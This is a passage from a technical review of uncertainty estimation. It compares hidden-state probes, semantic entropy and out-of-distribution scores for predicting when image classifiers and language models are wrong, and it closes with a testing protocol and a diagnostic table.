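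*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) made a similar comparison on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. It trained predictors on 24 features of the scores a model gave the options, with and without hidden states from the middle and final layers. Adding the hidden states clearly improved the predictions in two of eight combinations of model and dataset. The other six results were too uncertain to show whether the hidden states helped.

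### The case for hidden knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence that hidden states contain more information than the output. They asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who manufactured a vehicle or wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the correct answer was not among the samples, they added it. They then paired right answers with wrong answers to the same question and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

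One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability for each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs. The probability it gave to "True" when asked whether each answer was true did so in five, and a linear probe on the hidden states did so in all eight.

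Across all questions and models, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best output method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Because this design compares answers to the same question, a probe cannot succeed by recognizing difficult questions. But the probe learned from about 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, while the output scores had no training. A predictor trained on the output scores and the text of the answers might have closed part of the gap. The practical benefit was also small. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest among the 1,000 gave 23.7% correct answers, compared with 22.3% for the most probable sample and 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer.

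Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report much larger gains. They used 50 questions to find the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, then chose the option that lay furthest in that direction. Compared with choosing the most probable option, this raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points on science and exam questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

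Their baseline was untrained and weak. It scored the text of each option separately instead of having the model choose between lettered options. With this baseline, Llama-3.1-8B was only 46% accurate on the science questions, where guessing would give 25%.

The baseline is at a particular disadvantage on TruthfulQA because popular misconceptions get high probability despite being false. Fifty examples may also be enough to learn the cautious style of many true answers, so the gain on this benchmark is weak evidence of hidden factual knowledge.

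Armstrong and colleagues' method did not help with free-form answers. When they used the science-question direction to choose among five generated answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. They attribute this to the difference in format between the short options used to find the direction and the longer generated answers.

### Signals that come from the question

Even a matched comparison can overstate what hidden states reveal about a model's own uncertainty, because hidden states also encode the question, and some questions are harder for any model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's hidden states. On mathematical reasoning, those predictions were about as good as predictions from the first model's own hidden states.

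*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with simple features of the prompt, such as the subject of the question. The hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall and worsened them by 2.5 points on obscure subjects, but both differences were small enough to be noise. They helped more in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper suggests that this is because the model's own computation produces a refusal, so the hidden states must contain some trace of it, but they need not represent the outside facts that also determine whether an answer is correct.

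Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Early in the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, after 48 tokens and before it had stated an answer, a probe on its hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

Much of that advantage could come from the difficulty of the puzzles. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token confidence and simple facts about the question together predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but this estimate was too uncertain to establish an improvement.

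The probe detected more than the difficulty of the question. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of cases. A fine-tuned language model that read only the same visible tokens did about as well, so the information the probe found in the hidden states may also have been in the text. Hidden states are most likely to be useful at this early stage, when the output contains few signs of how the answer will turn out.

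### Semantic entropy as the alternative

Someone without access to hidden states can sample several answers, often 10 or 20, and check whether they agree. The standard measure is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues introduced. It is the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping by meaning, which Yin and colleagues also use for their training labels. A language-inference model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The full version weights each group by the total probability of its answers, while a simpler version uses the group's share of the samples.

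If five of ten answers are "10 cents" and five are "$0.10", the entropy of the exact wording is 0.69, using natural logarithms. The semantic entropy is 0 because all ten answers mean the same thing.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, compared semantic entropy with a score computed from hidden states without training. They sampled ten answers, took one middle-layer vector for each, and estimated how many independent directions the ten vectors covered. This estimate, called the effective rank, is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 10 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other.

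Averaged over four datasets, the hidden-state score beat semantic entropy by only 0.002 to 0.005 AUROC in each of the three models. Semantic entropy averaged 0.750 to 0.774, compared with 0.616 to 0.657 for token entropy. Neither the hidden-state score nor semantic entropy was trained, so their near tie suggests that most of the improvement over token entropy came from sampling several answers. The hidden-state score has the advantage of not needing a language-inference model.

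Methods that measure how much hidden states vary across sampled answers can also fail when the answers are very short. In Liang and colleagues' tests, an earlier such method, INSIDE, did no better than guessing on MMLU because the sampled answer letters had nearly identical hidden states.

| | Semantic entropy | Trained hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sampled answers, plus their probabilities in the full version | Activations inside the model |
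| Graded answers | None, except to set a threshold | Usually hundreds or thousands |
| Extra work per question | Several more answers and comparisons of their meaning | One small calculation |
| New kinds of question | Works without retraining | Often needs new graded answers |
| Typical failure | The model repeats the same wrong answer | The mistakes differ from those in the training data |

Most of the work for a probe comes at the start, while sampling requires extra generation for every question. If a probe needs 2,000 graded answers and semantic entropy needs ten samples per question, sampling will have used as many generated answers after 200 questions. Grading may take more work than generating the answers, though, and Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that a new type of question will often require grading a new set. Kossen, Han and colleagues avoided grading in *Semantic Entropy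 Probes* (2024) by training the probe to predict semantic entropy instead. Their method needs sampling only during training.

A probe may add little for a user who already samples several answers. In Kirin's experiments, once several samples were complete and their agreement was known, the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about when to withhold an answer. A user who can generate only one answer per question has more reason to try hidden states. Comparing the probe with a predictor trained on the same graded answers, but using token probabilities and the text, shows whether the activations are worth the extra work.

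## Testing whether the score measures epistemic uncertainty

A score can beat every baseline at spotting unfamiliar inputs and still be a poor guide to when the model is wrong. Postels and colleagues therefore consider OOD detection a necessary but not sufficient test of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that the score should rise as the model's accuracy falls and stay low, on average, for unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well, such as a cat on a purple sofa. Epistemic uncertainty depends on what a particular model has learned, whereas the model has no bearing on whether a photograph comes from a new source.

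*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty from whether an input is out of distribution. The paper treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's weights, which shrinks as training data accumulate. If an ensemble were trained on unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, its members might agree on every input, even giving a mouse the same label. Their epistemic uncertainty, in this narrow sense, would be close to zero, so a method could measure it perfectly and still fail to detect that the mouse is out of distribution.

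### A layer that finds the new camera but not the mistakes

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives 100 photographs, 20 of them from a new camera that adds a slight green tint. The tint does not affect the classifier's answers. The classifier mislabels 15% of each group, or 12 of the 80 familiar photographs and 3 of the 20 tinted ones. A human reviewer has time for 20 photographs, so the user wants to withhold the 20 predictions most likely to be wrong.

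An early-layer score ranks all the tinted photographs above all the others and is otherwise unrelated to the network's mistakes. The softmax score is high for 20 photographs, 12 familiar and 8 tinted, and the network misclassifies 12 of them (9 familiar and 3 tinted).

| | Early layer | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for unfamiliar photographs | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| AUROC for mistakes | 0.50 | 0.85 |
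| Mistakes among the 20 withheld | 3 | 12 |
| Accuracy on the other 80 | 85% | 96% |

The early layer's score is much better at OOD detection, but withholding the photographs it flags leaves accuracy unchanged at 85%. If the 20 unfamiliar photographs had shown mice, all 20 labels would have been wrong, and withholding them would have raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. The score's OOD AUROC would be 1.00 in both cases.

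Real networks show a similar split. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, using a 50-layer residual network and five random seeds. The Mahalanobis distance was best at telling corrupted images from clean ones, but it could not tell right predictions from wrong ones on the clean images. Most other methods scored within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network on that second task.

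Mucsányi and colleagues see the Mahalanobis result partly as a strength. The distance was also unrelated to disagreement among human annotators, a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, so a user could pair it with an ordinary softmax score without measuring the same thing twice. The method led in detection when the test corruptions were as strong as those it was trained on, but it lost that lead when they were one level stronger. DDU, which also relies on density in the last hidden layer, was the worst detector, with an AUROC of 0.675.

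In two broader comparisons, the best method depended on the task. In *probly*'s ImageNet tests, a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting images far from the training data, but not at deciding which predictions to withhold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared versions of epistemic uncertainty built on different loss functions. The difference of entropies worked best for out-of-distribution detection on CIFAR-10, while the version that matched the task's own loss worked best for deciding which predictions to withhold.

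### Changing the input step by step

A new dataset usually differs from the training data in many ways at once, so Postels and colleagues also moved test images away from the training data gradually. They rotated MNIST digits from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°, and added noise to SVHN house numbers, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 80 in steps of 10. At each step they recorded the network's accuracy and the AUROC for telling the altered images from the originals.

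Early layers raised the alarm soonest, after smaller changes than deeper layers needed. The deeper layers followed a course similar to that of Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Postels and colleagues take this as support for deeper layers when the score should reflect how well the model generalizes, and for early layers when detecting OOD data is the main aim. (The OOD results by depth, given earlier, show how much the second recommendation depends on the kind of image.)

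A weakness of this comparison is that it treats ensembles and dropout as the standard, though they may not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues examined 12 such methods on ImageNet and found a rank correlation of at least 0.78 between each method's epistemic and aleatoric estimates. They estimated that the dataset makes a correlation of 0.45 or less unavoidable. A layer that agrees with an ensemble may therefore be tracking total uncertainty.

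A high AUROC against the original images is also weak evidence that the score can identify individual mistakes. If a 40° rotation raises every digit's score by the same large amount, the AUROC for detecting the rotation will be close to 1, even if the score is no higher for the rotated digits that the network misclassifies than for those it classifies correctly. Repeat tests should include a second AUROC at each step, comparing the altered images that the network classifies correctly with those it misclassifies.

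Rotating a 6 by about 180° makes it look like a 9. The test counts the answer "9" as a mistake, but the image looks like a familiar 9, so no score should flag it. Noise avoids this problem because it never turns one digit into another, although strong noise can make a digit unreadable and so add aleatoric uncertainty.

### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

A good epistemic score should also stay low on inputs that are familiar but ambiguous. We can check this with Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that Mukhoti and colleagues used to test DDU. It mixes ordinary MNIST digits with digits that fit more than one label. The training set includes both kinds, so the ambiguous digits are familiar. FashionMNIST supplies the unfamiliar images.

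Jimenez and Katzfuss applied the test to their probabilistic skip connections, which read an intermediate layer chosen using familiar data. The skip connection replaced the network's own predictions with those of a logistic regression fitted to that layer. Density in the layer had to separate digits from clothing, and predictive entropy had to separate clean digits from ambiguous ones. The table gives AUROCs.

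| Network | Digits vs clothing (density) | Clean vs ambiguous digits (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, skip connection | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, skip connection | 1.0 | 0.95 |

ResNet-18 gets 0.99 on clothing with or without the change. A test on which working scores get close to the maximum can reveal a broken score, but it cannot rank the working ones. Because 0.99 could be rounded from anything between 0.985 and 0.995, one version could put up to three times as many pairs in the wrong order as the other without the table showing a difference.

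The test did reveal a weakness in VGG-16, which has no residual connections. The score ranked about 7% of the pairs wrongly when computed from the last hidden layer, and almost none when computed from the intermediate layer. This is direct evidence that an earlier layer can keep a difference that the last one partly loses, though images of shirts and digits are easy to tell apart.

In the entropy column, the skip connection did worse than the unchanged network in both architectures, but better than spectral normalization, which is the comparison Jimenez and Katzfuss stress. A user can avoid this drop in performance by taking the density from the intermediate layer and the entropy from the original output.

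Even a perfect result on this test would not settle whether the score measures epistemic uncertainty. A digit classifier cannot label a shirt correctly, so the test contains no unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well. Adding digits in unusual but legible handwriting would supply some. Swapping the two scores would also help, because density should hardly separate clean digits from ambiguous ones if it measures only epistemic uncertainty.

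### What correctness measures in a language model

Language model researchers mostly skip OOD detection and test whether a score predicts mistakes. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 used correctness as the target. Only three used a property of the question, such as whether it is ambiguous, unanswerable or unfamiliar. Testing against correctness ties the score to the model's performance, which the image tests often don't do, but a model can be wrong for several reasons.

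A probe trained on correctness receives the same label, "wrong", whether or not an error comes from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model answers a question about a composer incorrectly. It may never have learned the composer's birth date, which is epistemic uncertainty. The question may be ambiguous because two composers share the name, and more training would not settle which one the user meant. Or the question may ask for the composer's age at a premiere, and the model may know both dates but subtract them incorrectly. The probe can also rely on the question's topic and difficulty, as the previous section showed.

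Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested whether probes trained to recognize ambiguous questions could also predict three models' mistakes on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam questions. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and reading position, the AUROC averaged about 0.55, and in two it was below 0.5. Evidently, the features of the hidden states that mark a question as ambiguous don't also mark it as one the model will get wrong.

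Sensitivity to words of doubt in the prompt is also distinct from epistemic uncertainty. If a doctor writes that a scan "may" show a fracture, a model can represent the doctor's doubt without being unsure of anything itself. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025) study this sensitivity in *Mapping Clinical Doubt* and state that it is distinct from uncertainty quantification. They built 3,114 pairs of prompts, each offering a word of certainty such as "must" and a word of doubt such as "might" as options. One prompt in each pair ended with the letter of the first option and the other with the letter of the second. The distance between the two final hidden states grew with depth in three small models, from 2.67 to 31.96 in Llama-3.2-1B.

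This result needs a control even as a measure of sensitivity to doubt. The prompts end in different letters, so their hidden states would differ even if the options were "must" and "shall", neither of which expresses doubt. Sridhar and colleagues also did not scale the distances, which may grow with depth only because hidden states can be longer in deeper layers, so that growth is no reason to read epistemic uncertainty from the last layers.

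### Whether probes carry over to new questions

A probe that detects gaps in a model's knowledge should work on questions from a dataset it has never seen. The failures that Cohen and colleagues and Srey and colleagues found suggest that many probes learn something narrower. More favourable results come from tests that stay within one subject or one type of question:

- Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes on trivia questions, reading the hidden state before the model began its answer. The probes also worked on other knowledge datasets and beat the models' own stated confidence, in three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters.
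- *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe on school mathematics and tested it on olympiad problems, and the reverse. In both directions it beat all the baselines, with a slightly larger loss when it moved from the hard problems to the easy ones.

Moving from easy to hard questions can damage calibration far more than ranking. Hager and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 questions that their models nearly always answered correctly. Because this produced few mistakes to train on, they also tried switching off random parts of the attention layers while collecting the training data, then applying the probe to the intact model. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the probe reading the end of the answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of a right answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

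| Test questions | Model's accuracy | Probe | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.9% | Ordinary | 0.064 | 0.824 | 0.054 |
| ARC-Easy | 92.9% | With dropout | 0.099 | 0.791 | 0.199 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.6% | Ordinary | 0.423 | 0.741 | 0.455 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.6% | With dropout | 0.219 | 0.708 | 0.100 |
| GPQA | 24.7% | Ordinary | 0.494 | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| GPQA | 24.7% | With dropout | 0.227 | 0.624 | 0.179 |

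On GPQA, the ordinary probe still ranked answers better than chance, but its probabilities were off by 55 percentage points on average. Dropout removed much of this calibration error but did not improve the ranking. Even so, always forecasting 24.7%, the share of these questions the model gets right, would give a Brier score of 0.186, better than either probe's. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so the AUROCs have a standard error of about 0.05.

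Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes fail on new datasets because they rely on shortcuts such as answer length. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained a probe to detect whether that verdict was right. Right and wrong answers received each verdict equally often, so neither the answer nor the verdict alone predicts whether the verdict is right. All the training questions came from TriviaQA. The table compares this probe's AUROCs with those of an ordinary probe that reads the end of the answer.

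| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-2-2b | With verdict | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With verdict | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With verdict | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

The verdict helped in five of the six tests on new datasets. For Gemma and Llama, it helped despite a lower score on TriviaQA, as one would expect if the ordinary probe had learned shortcuts. For Qwen, the ordinary probe was already weak on TriviaQA, so the Qwen results provide little evidence about transfer.

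The balancing rules out fewer shortcuts than Bhandari and colleagues suggest. Suppose 80% of short answers are right and 80% of long ones are wrong. The verdict "True" is then correct for 80% of short answers, and "False" for 80% of long ones. A nonlinear probe can combine length with the verdict and be right 80% of the time without detecting whether the model knows the answer. The improvement may also come from the reading position rather than the labels, since the model processes the verdict after it has the complete answer. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that the two probes read different tokens and that their experiment cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

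PopQA also shows that ambiguity can affect grading. Its questions are about obscure and sometimes ambiguous names, and the models often asked for clarification instead of answering. The automatic grader marked those replies wrong.

Some shortcuts are easy to check for. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model would solve a programming task. The paper therefore regressed each hidden-state dimension on prompt length and trained the probe on the residuals. This removes only the linear effect of length. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, is a stricter check.

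### A test protocol

The following order keeps the later steps from influencing the earlier ones.

1. Build the baselines with equal effort. Apply the same kind of score to the last hidden layer, and compute at least one output score. If the hidden-layer score learns from graded answers, train a predictor on output features with the same answers, as in the matched comparisons of the previous section. Allow every method the same number of settings to try.
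2. Choose near and far shifts. For ImageNet, *probly* uses SSB-hard and NINCO as near data, and iNaturalist and a set of textures as far data. Add a corruption that grows in steps, and one change that the model handles well, like the green tint. For a language model, hold out whole datasets, including some harder than the training questions.
3. Within each shift, measure how well the score separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Also report accuracy after withholding a fixed share of predictions, especially if a method changes the network. In Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, two methods that train the network to output a distribution over class probabilities were the best at ranking their own mistakes. They lost that advantage once withholding was the measure, because they made more mistakes to begin with.
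4. Check calibration separately. A distance is not a probability, so fit a logistic regression from score to error rate on familiar validation data, then see whether the predicted error rates hold under each shift. Of the 146 papers on correctness in Liang and colleagues' survey, 81 reported only ranking measures. The opposite omission is as bad, since a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy has no calibration error and ranks nothing.
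5. Train the network several times, not just the score. A gain may be no larger than the variation between single runs, as in Ray's test of CenterLoss. Averaging five runs of each method cuts that variation by more than half.
6. Fix the layer, the direction of the score, the threshold and any weights before looking at the test shifts, since a detector fitted to one OOD dataset may fail on others, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also warns. If the results lead to a new choice of layer, the next test needs new shifts.

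### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| High AUROC for unfamiliar inputs, about 0.5 for mistakes | The score responds to changes that do not affect the model's answers |
| The score jumps at faint noise while accuracy holds | The layer is too early for predicting mistakes |
| AUROC far below 0.5 on one kind of input | Those inputs are plainer than the training data, or have unusually short activation vectors |
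| Strong result on one shift, weak on the next | The choice of layer, weights or direction used data from the first shift |
| Every version scores about 0.99 | The test is too easy to rank them |
| Many false alarms on new familiar inputs | The threshold comes from the training inputs, or the density model has too many parameters |
| The best layer changes from one training run to the next | The layers differ by less than the runs do |
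| A probe works on new questions from its training datasets but not on other datasets | It has learned topic, length or format |
| Fair ranking but poor calibration on hard questions | The training questions were too easy |
| Low calibration error but an AUROC near 0.5 | The score is almost constant |
| A probe flags questions that the model asked the user to clarify | The grader counted requests for clarification as mistakes |
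| A probe beats softmax but not a trained output predictor | The gain came from the graded answers, not from the hidden states |
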